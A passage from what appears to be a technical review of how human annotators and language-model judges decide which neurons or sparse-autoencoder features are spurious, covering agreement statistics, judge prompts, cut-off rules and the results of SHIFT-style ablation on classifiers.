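| Main object | 4 | The focus is on the leg and head |
| Background | 3 | The focus is on the background |
| Background | 5 | The focus is on the mountain behind |
| Main object | 3 | The red area is on the ibex |
| Separate object | 5 | The mountain is not part of the ibex |

The workers voted three to two that the neuron was spurious, so one different answer from the majority would have reversed the verdict. Their reasons show that they disagreed about what the neuron encodes, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex. Testing the neuron on photographs of ibexes indoors and of mountains without ibexes would probably have settled the question. A majority vote doesn't record this disagreement, and gives the neuron the same label as one that all five workers called spurious.

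Workers took the class into account. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a neuron, probably for mountains, that workers judged spurious for the classes "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". This is encouraging because a judge who ignored the class would have given the same answer each time.

Singla and colleagues also repeated the follow-up study for all 5,000 pairs, with images from the top 260 in each class. Workers confirmed that the neuron kept its meaning in 4,763 cases, which included 96.5 per cent of the core neurons but only 86.8 per cent of the spurious ones. In the first study, 95 per cent of the spurious neurons had passed with 65 images. The second test was harder to pass because it covered more of each neuron's range and asked workers to compare three sets of images. Even so, 83 of the 630 spurious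 verdicts concern neurons whose meaning did not clearly hold beyond the images that activated them most strongly.

### Describing the pattern first

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) asked crowdworkers what a neuron encodes before asking whether it was relevant. Each worker saw three strongly activating images from each of two classes, along with the class names. The worker said whether the images shared a visual pattern and, if so, described it in a few words. The worker then decided, for each class, whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings.

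Using two classes helps separate properties that occur together. Photographs of baseball players share a uniform, a bat, grass and often a fence, and any of these could be activating the neuron. If photographs from another class activate it too, the worker can rule out whatever the two classes don't share. The method can still fail when the classes share several properties, as Singla and Feizi point out, since the workers had no heatmaps to show which one activated the neuron.

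The workers described one pattern as a chain-link fence and judged it spurious for "ballplayer". When the researchers edited a fence into other photographs, the classifier changed its answer to "ballplayer", so it was using the fence. Wong and colleagues say they chose the distinction between an object and its surroundings because people can easily check it. That choice makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also means neither Wong and colleagues nor Singla and Feizi tested people on hard questions of relevance, like the one about maternity wards.

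The classifier can also affect how easily people recognise a pattern. Wong and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one whose final layer used only 20 to 30 neurons per class. Workers could identify the shared pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the second classifier, and they judged a smaller share of the patterns they identified to be spurious.

### When researchers judge

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) had a machine-learning researcher judge all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, the researcher inspected ten components, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A component counted as spurious only if an image generated to activate it showed mainly something other than the object, the five training images that activated it most strongly consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. The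 researcher spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and marked 337 components as spurious.

A second person then checked these 337 components and rejected 15 of them. This removed some false alarms, but nobody rechecked the roughly 9,660 components that the first researcher hadn't marked, so any spurious ones among them were missed. The second person also knew that the first had marked every component on the list. Kappa can't be calculated from the 322 confirmations, because it requires both people to have judged the same components, including those the first didn't mark.

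Neuhaus and colleagues found several cues that the crowdworkers had not, including bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car". For hummingbirds, at least, the workers missed the cue because of which neurons were selected for them to judge. All five responded to similar images and none highlighted the bird feeder, so even a very good judge could not have rejected it.

For SHIFT, Marks and colleagues themselves judged the relevance of the 67 Pythia features and report no second rater. So nobody can calculate agreement between raters for the best-known example of this judgment, and readers can't tell how many of the 55 rejections were close calls. The researchers also tried to judge individual neurons this way, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

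### Ratings of interpretability

Marks and colleagues asked other people how interpretable their features were, not whether they were irrelevant to the task. Raters saw the tokens that activated a feature most, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers ablated it, and example passages with the active words shaded. They then described the feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings.

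| How the researchers chose the units | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| 30 with the largest effects on a grammar task | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| 30 with the largest effects on the profession classifier | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The features behind the profession classifier were much easier to interpret than random ones, which is further evidence that SHIFT's judges had easy features to judge. Features for the grammar task, where the model must match a verb to its subject, would have been harder to judge. For neurons, having a large effect made little difference to how easy they were to interpret.

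These ratings measure how well people feel they understand a feature, so a rater could score a feature highly and still describe it wrongly, as the judge did with the invented "she" feature. Marks and colleagues report only averages, not how many people took part or how closely they agreed.

Marks and colleagues recruited the raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They call the raters crowdworkers, but the raters probably knew far more about language models than most people on Mechanical Turk. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the results and expect that annotations from a random sample of people would have varied more.

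These raters often labelled features by topic and missed the grammar. With biographies, this habit tends to make judges miss cues, but in the grammar task it would make them remove relevant features. For example, if a feature for plural nouns had strong examples about elections, a judge might call it "politics" and ablate it, although the model needs it to choose between "is" and "are".

Marks and colleagues suggest testing other instructions to correct this. One simple possibility is to ask judges for two descriptions, one of the words that activate the feature and their grammatical role, and one of what the passages are about. A judge who must give both is less likely to stop after writing "hospital".

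### Two experts and forty features

Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest figures on agreement between people, though they didn't ask about relevance either. A language-model agent described what activates each feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responded to words about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated these descriptions for 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the automatic system's scores.

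They rated how plausible the explanation of the connection was, from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.83. They also sorted the features by whether the input and output had the same meaning, different but connected meanings, or no clear connection. They agreed on 28 features, with a kappa of 0.58.

With only 40 features, both estimates are rough. The standard error given earlier implies 95 per cent intervals of about 0.64 to 1 for plausibility and 0.38 to 0.78 for the three groups. These intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that the second task produced less agreement.

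For the three groups, a raw agreement of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.576 imply a chance agreement of about 0.29. If both annotators had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least one third, so they must have used the labels at different rates. Perhaps one needed less evidence than the other to accept that two meanings were connected. A clearer rule for borderline cases might reduce this kind of disagreement, but more examples of each feature might not.

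Judging relevance is probably more like the second task, because the judge has to decide whether the feature and the occupation are connected in the right way, not just whether a description fits. If so, experts would agree less about relevance than 0.83 suggests. The annotators also had an easier starting point than SHIFT's judges, because the agent had already written and refined the explanations they assessed.

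### Authors, domain experts and crowdworkers

The three kinds of judge have different strengths:

| Judges | Cost | Knowledge | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Their own time | Understand the method and the task | Know the cue, and want the repair to work |
| Domain experts | Usually the highest hourly rate | Can settle questions such as whether midwives are nurses | May accept a correlation because they see it every day |
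| Crowdworkers | About 50 cents for five verdicts in Salient ImageNet | General knowledge | Follow the wording literally, and may rush |

Money is rarely a reason to avoid a second judge. Singla and Feizi paid 10 cents per verdict, an average of $8 an hour by their account, so all 5,800 verdicts cost about $580 before any fees. At that hourly rate, having five people read the fuller evidence pages recommended earlier for all 67 of SHIFT's features would cost around $180. Finding people who can follow the pages is harder. They would have to read 40 passages and test edited sentences, which takes longer than the 45 seconds a worker spends on five photographs.

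Researchers can be even quicker. The first labeller for Neuhaus and colleagues averaged less than five seconds per component. That may be enough time to recognise a bird feeder, but it would not be enough to notice that a feature responds to "she" in every passage when the first five passages are about hospitals.

None of these studies asked nurses, doctors or other domain experts to judge relevance, so the argument for using them is based on their knowledge of the subject. A clinician can say whether a patient's sex affects the risk of a disease, which neither a crowdworker nor a machine-learning researcher can be expected to know. But experts can still miss hidden cues. The physicians who read nursing notes for Adam and colleagues could barely guess the patients' race, although a model could predict it well.

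Authors have the opposite problem, because they often know the cue before they start. This helps them spot some relevant features, since a judge looking for gender will notice at once that "née" matters. But it also makes it easier to reject doubtful features, such as one for childcare, and to overlook cues that nobody has mentioned. Suppose most professors' biographies came from university websites and most nurses' from hospital websites. A judge looking for gender might keep a feature for the layout of a university web page because it seems to be about academic work.

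Wang and colleagues give a real example of a cue that people had missed. Researchers often use a set of celebrity photographs to study classifiers of hair colour, and the known cue in that benchmark is gender. Wang and colleagues inspected the neurons and found some that responded to faces. The people in the images that activated these neurons most strongly appeared to be of a different race from those in the images that activated them most weakly, so a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair. They believe they were the first to report this. It is only suggestive evidence of bias, since most earlier researchers were not inspecting neurons, but it shows that people who know one cue can still miss another. It also shows that, despite Singla and Feizi's warning, people can sometimes detect race with this method if the page includes images that activate the neuron weakly.

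### A procedure for human verdicts

For an important classifier with a list about as long as SHIFT's, a team could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the judges.** Use at least three, including one who knows the subject and one from outside the project. The person who selected the features prepares the pages and doesn't judge. All the judges practise on a few features that are not on the list.

2. **Hide what could influence them.** The judges work separately, see the features in different random orders, and use the evidence page recommended earlier. At least one judge receives a version of the guideline that describes the task without naming the cue. For the nurse-or-professor task, this version would say what to keep but would not mention gender. If this judge keeps many features that the others reject, the team learns how much the verdicts depend on knowing the cue.

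3. **Ask for a description, a verdict and a reason.** Besides the description and verdict that the guideline already requires, the judges quote the words or passages that led to the verdict and rate their confidence.

4. **Allow "unsure".** Salient ImageNet's workers had to choose one of three answers, so a worker who couldn't tell had to guess, and the guess counted as much as any other vote. The judges should say whether they are unsure what the feature encodes or unsure whether it is relevant. Before they start, the team decides what happens to a feature that stays unresolved.

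5. **Measure agreement before any discussion.** Once the judges have talked, their verdicts are no longer independent. The team keeps the original answers even if a judge later has a change of mind.

6. **Adjudicate by cause.** If the descriptions differ, as they did for the ibex, someone collects new passages or edits a sentence to find out who is right. If the judges agree on the description but not on relevance, the person responsible for the task decides, adds the rule to the guideline and applies it to similar features. A majority vote would hide the difference between these two cases.

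7. **Check some undisputed verdicts of both kinds.** A new judge, who doesn't know the earlier verdicts, receives a random sample of features that everyone rejected and features that everyone kept. Checking only the rejected ones, as Neuhaus and colleagues did, can correct wrong removals but can't find a missed cue.

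## Using a language model as the judge

At the pace estimated earlier, a person would need more than 2,000 hours to read the full evidence pages for one of Pythia's dictionaries. Several teams have therefore used a language model instead. Its verdicts are inexpensive, but researchers have rarely compared them with people's verdicts on whether a feature is relevant to a task.

### The judge in the automated version of SHIFT

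*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* replaced SHIFT's human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since superseded. For each feature, the model received the five passages with the strongest activation from a random sample of 10,000 texts, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths shown. It also received the five tokens that the feature promotes most.

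The model had to score the feature's relation to each concept on a list, such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse":

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most of the examples and promoted tokens are clearly related to the concept |
| 3 | About half are directly related |
| 2 | Only some examples are directly related, and some others distantly |
| 1 | No example is directly related, but single tokens may be distantly related to the concept's general field |
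| 0 | No example is related even distantly |

Before scoring, the model summarised the passages in one sentence and the promoted tokens in another, then discussed its decision in up to three more. Separate summaries are sensible because a feature's inputs and outputs can suggest different meanings. They also let a reader see whether a bad score came from misreading the evidence or misjudging its relation to the concept.

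Five top passages are little evidence for judging a feature. In the invented example, five such passages made the "she" feature look like a feature for nursing. The sample of 10,000 texts is also small for rare features, since a feature active in one text out of 5,000 would appear in only about two of them.

Four worked examples showed the model how to score. In one, the feature is active on broadcasting words in passages about an Irish pirate radio station and an NBC news executive. The example gives the feature a 4 for "filmmaker" and a 0 for everything else, including gender. The 0 for gender is a useful lesson because the passage calls the executive "she", but the feature is not active on that word. The 4 for "filmmaker" is harder to defend because neither passage is about making films, and a strict reader of the rubric might give a 1 or a 2. A judge that learned from this example could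 also give high scores to features only loosely related to a profession, such as a 4 for "nurse" to a feature active on words about hospital car parks.

The researchers obtained the kappas discussed earlier, 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, after improving the prompt using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. They don't say whether the kappas come from those examples, how many people did the labelling, or whether those people had already seen the model's ratings. It is also unclear whether they calculated the kappas from the full scores of 0 to 4 or only from the verdicts based on those scores.

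### How a score becomes an ablation

The researchers noticed that the model often gave a 0 to features that were related to the concept, though they don't report the rate. One of their instructions may have contributed. If the model could find no coherent description of a feature, it had to label the feature unrelated to every concept. A feature the model couldn't describe therefore got the same score as one it described and judged unrelated.

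To compensate, they decided to "keep" any feature with a score of 1 or higher, which could mean keeping it in the classifier or keeping it on the list for ablation. For SHIFT, the paper describes ablating the features that the judge scores as unrelated to the desired concept, so a score of 1 should keep a feature in the classifier. But the paper also describes a second test, which ablates the features related to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes get worse. In that test, a score of 1 should keep a feature on the ablation list.

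The effect of a mistaken 0 on a repair depends on the rule for choosing which features to ablate. If the team ablates features rated as unrelated to profession, a mistaken 0 for a nursing feature means the team wrongly removes it. If the team ablates features rated as related to gender, a mistaken 0 for a "she" feature means the team fails to remove it. The table applies both rules to invented scores, with a cut-off of 1.

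| Feature | Gender | Nurse or professor | Ablate if unrelated to profession | Ablate if related to gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 4 | 0 | Ablated | Ablated |
| "RN" | 0 | 4 | Kept | Kept |
| Maternity care | 2 | 4 | Kept | Ablated |
| A date format used only on hospital websites | 0 | 0 | Ablated | Kept |
| A nursing feature that the judge did not understand | 0 | 0 | Ablated | Kept |

The profession rule removes the date format even though nobody listed it as a cue. This is an advantage because SHIFT is meant to work when nobody knows the cue beforehand. However, the same rule removes the nursing feature that the judge did not understand. The gender rule keeps that feature but can remove only the cue that someone has named.

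A low cut-off makes the profession rule less likely to remove useful features, but also less likely to remove cues. One token with a distant connection to nursing is enough to keep a feature, and the broadcasting example encourages the judge to find such connections. The judge can make both kinds of mistake on the same list, giving some useful features a 0 and scoring some cues too high. A single kappa doesn't show which mistake is more common. Since the scores for both concepts are available, a team could apply both rules and have a person review the features where the rules disagree.

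### Written guidelines and four grades of relevance

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, asked a language model directly whether a feature was relevant to a task. The three tasks were detecting toxic requests to a chatbot, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and telling pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in conversations between patients and doctors. Their dictionary had 65,536 features, far too many for people to judge.

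The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, since superseded by newer ones. It read the ten text spans that activated a feature most strongly, each at most 32 tokens long and taken from the task's own data, then summarised their common pattern or answered "Cannot Tell". In a separate conversation, the same model checked whether the summary was accurate. Finally, it used a written guideline for the task to grade the feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No".

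Wu and colleagues count a feature as unintended only if it has a clear meaning. This treats unintelligible features in the opposite way to the SHIFT judge, which scores them as unrelated. The cut-off between the grades is less clear. According to the main text of the paper, any grade other than "Yes" makes a feature unintended, but in the appendix only grades below "Probably" do. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, a later paper by a team that includes two of the same researchers, use the four grades with a third cut-off:

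| Grade | Wu and colleagues, main text | Wu and colleagues, appendix | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Probably | Unintended | Relevant | Relevant |
| Maybe | Unintended | Unintended | Relevant |
| No | Unintended | Unintended | Irrelevant |

A feature graded "Maybe" could therefore be ablated or kept, depending on the cut-off. If many features get the two middle grades, the choice of cut-off could affect a repair more than the choice of model.

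Wu and colleagues used the verdicts in two ways. They subtracted the unintended features from the activations, as in SHIFT, and they trained the classifier with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\lVert \theta W_{-} \rVert_1$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification error, $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights, and the columns of $W_{-}$ are the directions of the unintended features. The product $\theta W_{-}$ measures how far the classifier's weights point along each of those directions, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also discourages the classifier from using a feature the judge missed if that feature's direction is similar to that of a feature the judge caught.

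The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. "Best rival" is the best of several standard methods for helping a classifier generalise.

| Task | Ordinary training with early stopping | Best rival | Ablation only | Ablation and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 41.0 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
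| Preferred replies | 69.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Diagnosis | 63.2 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

The full method did best on all three tasks, although the gain on diagnosis is uncertain because those scores varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of about 6 points). Ablation alone hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from adding the penalty. These results are only weak evidence that the model's verdicts were right, because Wu and colleagues did not try penalising an equal number of features chosen at random. They also don't report how many features the model flagged, or how often people agreed with its verdicts.

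They do publish some examples, which they consider reasonable. In two easy cases for toxic requests, the model graded "Yes" for a feature about people asking for their boss's home address and "No" for one about the word "According". A harder case comes from the task about preferred replies. One feature's spans include a mayonnaise "called" something, an expansion pack for a computer game, a George Harrison song and the Goldberg Variations. The model described these as references to diverse cultural items and graded the feature "Yes" for helpfulness. The spans look more like places where a text introduces a name or a title, which has no obvious connection with whether a reply is helpful. If so, the model made the same mistake as the human annotators who named a topic and overlooked the grammar.

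Mistakes like this may be more serious when the verdicts affect a language model's training. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* lists concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) among the follow-ups to SHIFT. This method removes unwanted directions while the language model is trained on new data, so a wrong verdict can change what the model learns.

### An audit of one kind of verdict

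Li and colleagues wanted to improve training data rather than repair a classifier. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the features relevant to a task, found which of these the existing data never activated, and generated new examples to activate them. They also had people check some of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

Two graduate-level annotators independently reviewed a random sample of features that the model had judged relevant. They saw the same text spans as the model and labelled each feature relevant, irrelevant or unclear. A feature counted as relevant or irrelevant only if both annotators chose that label, and every disagreement counted as unclear.

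| Task | Confirmed relevant | Irrelevant | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Preferred replies | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Following instructions | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The paper's table gives 200 features per task, while the text gives 100, with about 5 per cent unclear. With either sample size, the annotators confirmed most of the model's "relevant" verdicts. But they saw only the evidence given to the model, so they could easily have made the same mistakes about features whose top passages are misleading.

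The audit also leaves out the "irrelevant" verdicts, which matter more for a repair because SHIFT ablates the features that a judge calls irrelevant. Suppose a model judges 1,000 features and calls 200 relevant, of which 168 really are. If 2 per cent of the other 800 are also relevant, ablating them all would wrongly remove 16 features. If 20 per cent are relevant, it would wrongly remove 160, nearly half of the features that the task needs. An audit of only the 200 would find 168 correct verdicts in both cases.

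Li and colleagues also tested how much mistakes would matter by randomly reversing some of the relevance labels for toxicity detection. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds toxic requests with fewer false alarms. The area fell from 62.6 per cent to 61.6 per cent with a tenth of the labels reversed, and to 59.7 per cent with a fifth reversed. Training without the generated data gave 39.0 per cent.

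This tolerance probably would not extend to repairing a classifier. Reversing labels at random spreads mistakes across unrelated features, whereas a real judge may be wrong about every feature of one kind, such as all those responding to "she" in hospital stories. Generating a few unnecessary examples also does little harm compared with leaving the cue in a classifier. In another comparison, generating data for randomly chosen features raised the score from 39.0 to 50.6, about half of the full improvement. Because a method can do fairly well even with poor relevance verdicts, its success is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

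### When "irrelevant" is the default

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on four separate tasks and looked for features that the training had disrupted. GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the judge, assigned each feature to one of seven categories after reading only its short description on Neuronpedia, without seeing any passages. Six categories were for things an assistant might need, such as code, reasoning or safety. The seventh, "Collateral", was for random trivia and other unrelated content, and Chopra instructed the judge to choose it by default if a feature seemed unrelated to any assistant capability.

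After training on mathematical word problems, five of the ten disrupted features in an early layer fell into this default category. Chopra takes results like this as evidence that training disturbs features unrelated to the task. That may be true, but features with vague or wrong descriptions also end up in a default category. For example, a test sentence showed that "third-person singular verbs" was the wrong description of the feature that responds to "Hates". A judge given that description would have no way to notice the error.

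The categories also don't match the tasks. A feature for prices or distances might be useful in word problems, but a judge could reasonably decide that it fits none of the six assistant categories. In the prompt, Chopra told the judge that the features came from a study of fine-tuning and called the last category "Collateral Damage", which suggests the conclusion in advance. Chopra asked the judge for a confidence score and a one-sentence reason, but reports no comparison with human verdicts.

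With so few features, a few doubtful verdicts could change the results. Changing one verdict would move the share for word problems by ten percentage points. For a software-tool task, the "Collateral" share in a late layer fell from 42.5 per cent with the smallest dictionary to 12 per cent with the largest. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly. If so, a judge's rate of "irrelevant" verdicts depends partly on the dictionary as well as on the effects of training.

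The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Judge | Evidence | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five passages and five promoted tokens | Kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Ten short passages | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Ten short passages | Only for features judged relevant |
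| Chopra | GPT-5.4-mini | A short description | None reported |

All these judges are older or smaller than the best models now available. Current models would probably misread fewer passages and might give fewer mistaken zeros. But a better model can't make up for passages it isn't given, or determine where the team meant to put the cut-off.

### Predicting activation is a different task

Researchers also use language models to predict whether a feature will be active on a given text, as in the detection scores described earlier. Even a judge that predicted activation perfectly might be poor at judging relevance. Researchers can check its predictions by running the text through the model that contains the feature and measuring the feature's strength. To make these predictions, the judge only has to compare the text with the feature's description, and doesn't need to know what the classifier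 is for. If the task changed from classifying profession to classifying gender, its predictions about a feature for "she" would stay the same, but the correct judgment about the feature's relevance would reverse.

Liu and colleagues' automatic system scored how well an explanation connected a feature's inputs with its outputs. When scores of 4 or 5 counted as a pass, the system agreed with one human annotator on 38 of 40 features and with the other on 37, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. So an automatic judge can match experts on whether an explanation is plausible. But this doesn't show that it can judge whether a feature is relevant to a task, because "responds to words about maternity and promotes words about childbirth" is a plausible explanation whether or not an occupation classifier should use the feature.

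### Repeatability, wording and shared mistakes

Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most likely answer each time. This makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't make the verdicts more reliable, because a judge can give the same answer every time to the same prompt and still give a different one after a trivial change to the prompt. To measure repeatability, researchers have to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict.

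van der Ben and colleagues did this for the scores that language models give to feature descriptions. The table shows how well features kept their scores when the researchers paraphrased the description, or had a different model write it. As before, a value of 1 means that a feature always keeps its score.

| Score | Paraphrased, Pythia-160M | Paraphrased, Apertus-8B | Different model, Pythia-160M | Different model, Apertus-8B |
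|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Purity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

A judge's sensitivity to wording depends heavily on the task. Paraphrasing a feature's description made little difference to detection, which concerns whole passages, but fuzzing, which concerns single tokens, gave unreliable scores even though the description's meaning had not changed. A team therefore can't assume that a judge is robust because the same model was robust on another task.

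This is only indirect evidence about relevance. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions but not the judge's instructions, and the same model, Gemini Flash, did all the scoring. None of the four relevance studies reports how rewording the guideline affects the verdicts. Caution is warranted because one sentence in the instructions was enough to mislead people judging the dog's limbs in Salient ImageNet.

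A second model, like a second human judge, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, descriptions stayed similar whatever they changed, including the describing model, so two models may well misread the same misleading passages in the same way. The check by Wu and colleagues has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote each summary and verified it against the same text spans. This check might catch an invented detail, but it would probably miss that a list of "cultural items" was really a list of names.

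Models can also share biases unrelated to the page. Many of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested may have similar training data, and models from the same company are likely to be even more alike. A team has to measure how often different models wrongly reject the same features on its own list, using human verdicts for comparison, rather than rely on how many models agree.

### Setting up a judge

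The judge should receive the same guideline and evidence page as a human judge. The instructions need to keep a failure to understand the feature separate from a verdict that it is irrelevant. They might read:

> Read the evidence about this feature. First describe the words that activate it and their grammatical role. Then describe what the passages are about and what the feature promotes. Quote the evidence you used. Apply the guideline and choose one answer: relevant; irrelevant; conditionally relevant, with the condition; unclear what the feature encodes; unclear whether it is relevant. Do not choose "irrelevant" just because you cannot find a pattern.

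The worked examples should include difficult cases. One could show a feature active on "she" in passages about hospitals, with "irrelevant" as the answer. Another could show a feature with only a loose connection to nursing, such as hospital parking, so that the judge doesn't learn to accept every association. None of these features should come from the list the judge will evaluate.

If the team also wants graded scores, it should ask for one score for the desired concept and another for each known cue. Before it sees the results, it should write down which scores lead to ablation. The rule should be as precise as "leave the feature in the classifier if its score for profession is 1 or higher", since the SHIFT judge shows that "keep if 1 or higher" is not precise enough.

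### Calibrating it against people

People need to label two sets of features, one for tuning the instructions and one for the final measurement, without seeing the model's answers. If two or more people label each feature, the team can also compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement among people. A kappa of 0.5 between model and person is close to the human level if two experts reach 0.55 on the same features, but well below it if they reach 0.9.

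The final set should include both features that the judge rejected and features that it kept, because the judge can make a different kind of mistake in each group. Suppose the judge has rejected 900 features, and people check 60 of them at random and find no mistakes. If 5 per cent of the rejections were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6 per cent. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 5 per cent, but this still allows up to 45 wrong removals. Checking only ten features would be of little use, since it would find no mistakes 60 per cent of the time at the same error rate.

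Human verdicts also help the team choose a cut-off for the model's scores. In the following invented example, people judged 200 features that a model had scored for their relation to profession.

| Model's score | Features | Relevant, according to people | Irrelevant, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

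Ablating only the features with a score of 0 causes 12 wrong removals and leaves 32 irrelevant features in the classifier. Ablating those with a score of 1 as well causes 21 wrong removals and leaves 11 irrelevant features. Including those with a score of 2 raises the wrong removals to 33 and leaves 3 irrelevant features.

The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, ablating features scored 0 or 1 gives the fewest mistakes, 32. If leaving an irrelevant feature in is twice as bad as a wrong removal, ablating features scored 2 as well is better. If a wrong removal is three times as bad as leaving an irrelevant feature in, the team should ablate only features scored 0. Not every irrelevant feature carries the cue, so a team that knows the cue should separately count the features that carry it. The team should choose the cut-off on the tuning set and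 then measure the mistakes on the final set.

Next, the team should repeat some of the judgments with changes that ought to make no difference, such as a new draw of passages, a different order or a paraphrase of the guideline. If a verdict changes, a person should review the feature. A model's reported confidence is useful for choosing which features to review only if comparison with the human labels shows that the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

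The team can also test the judge with a change that should alter its verdicts. They can reverse the task, so that the classifier should identify gender and ignore profession, and ask about the same features again. The verdicts on "she" and "RN" should then reverse. If the judge still keeps "RN" and rejects "she", it is applying a general rule about which features are acceptable instead of using the task description. The team can also include a few deliberately misleading pages, such as the one with five hospital passages for "she", along with versions that have the wider sample and the edited sentences. If the judge is right only on the wider versions, the team needs to improve the evidence more than the prompt.

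For a list as short as SHIFT's, a person can read every evidence page, and the model is mainly useful for flagging features that deserve a second look. For thousands of features, people can concentrate on those that are unclear, have unstable verdicts or have large effects on the classifier, plus a random sample of the rest. They should not see the effect sizes while they judge. Whenever the team changes the model, the guideline or the evidence page, it has to measure the error rates again. If it used the old results to make the change, it has to measure them on new features.

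## Testing the verdicts by removing the features

Comparing judges shows only whether they agree. Researchers can also ablate the rejected features and measure whether the classifier still relies on gender, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the features. But this tests all the verdicts together, and the ablation can succeed even if some of them are wrong.

### SHIFT's results

Marks and colleagues measured three kinds of accuracy for each classifier on the balanced set, all given as percentages. Profession accuracy is how often the output matches the person's occupation. Gender accuracy is how often the same output matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should have a gender accuracy of about 50 per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of occupation and gender.

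| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any ablation | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Features judged irrelevant ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| The same, then refitted | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
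| Features chosen with gender labels ablated | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT clearly repaired both classifiers. After refitting, they did about as well as classifiers trained on the balanced set, although their own training data contained no male nurses or female professors.

The first two scores also show where the improvement came from. In half of the balanced set (male professors and female nurses), occupation and gender point to the same answer. In the other half they conflict. If $P$ is profession accuracy and $G$ is gender accuracy, then

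$$\text{accuracy where they agree} = P + G - 50, \qquad \text{accuracy where they conflict} = P - G + 50$$

For Pythia, ablation raised accuracy on the conflicting biographies from 24.5 to 84.5 per cent and lowered it on the others from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent. Gender had been helping the classifier with those other biographies, so the drop of about seven points doesn't prove that any feature was wrongly removed.

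Before refitting, Gemma's accuracy on the conflicting biographies averaged 74.5 per cent, and the worst group scored 50.0, so the other conflicting group must have scored 99.0. A missed gender cue is unlikely to explain this gap, since gender accuracy was close to 50. It is more likely that the classifier was choosing one occupation too often.

Ablation can lower accuracy even if every verdict is right. If a feature adds 2 to the average biography's score, setting its strength to zero lowers the average score by 2, but the threshold between "nurse" and "professor" stays where it was. Refitting the classifier moves the threshold, and setting the feature to its average strength instead of zero also avoids most of the problem. A team that sees accuracy fall should try adjusting the threshold before it concludes that the judge removed a useful feature.

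### What the match with labelled data shows

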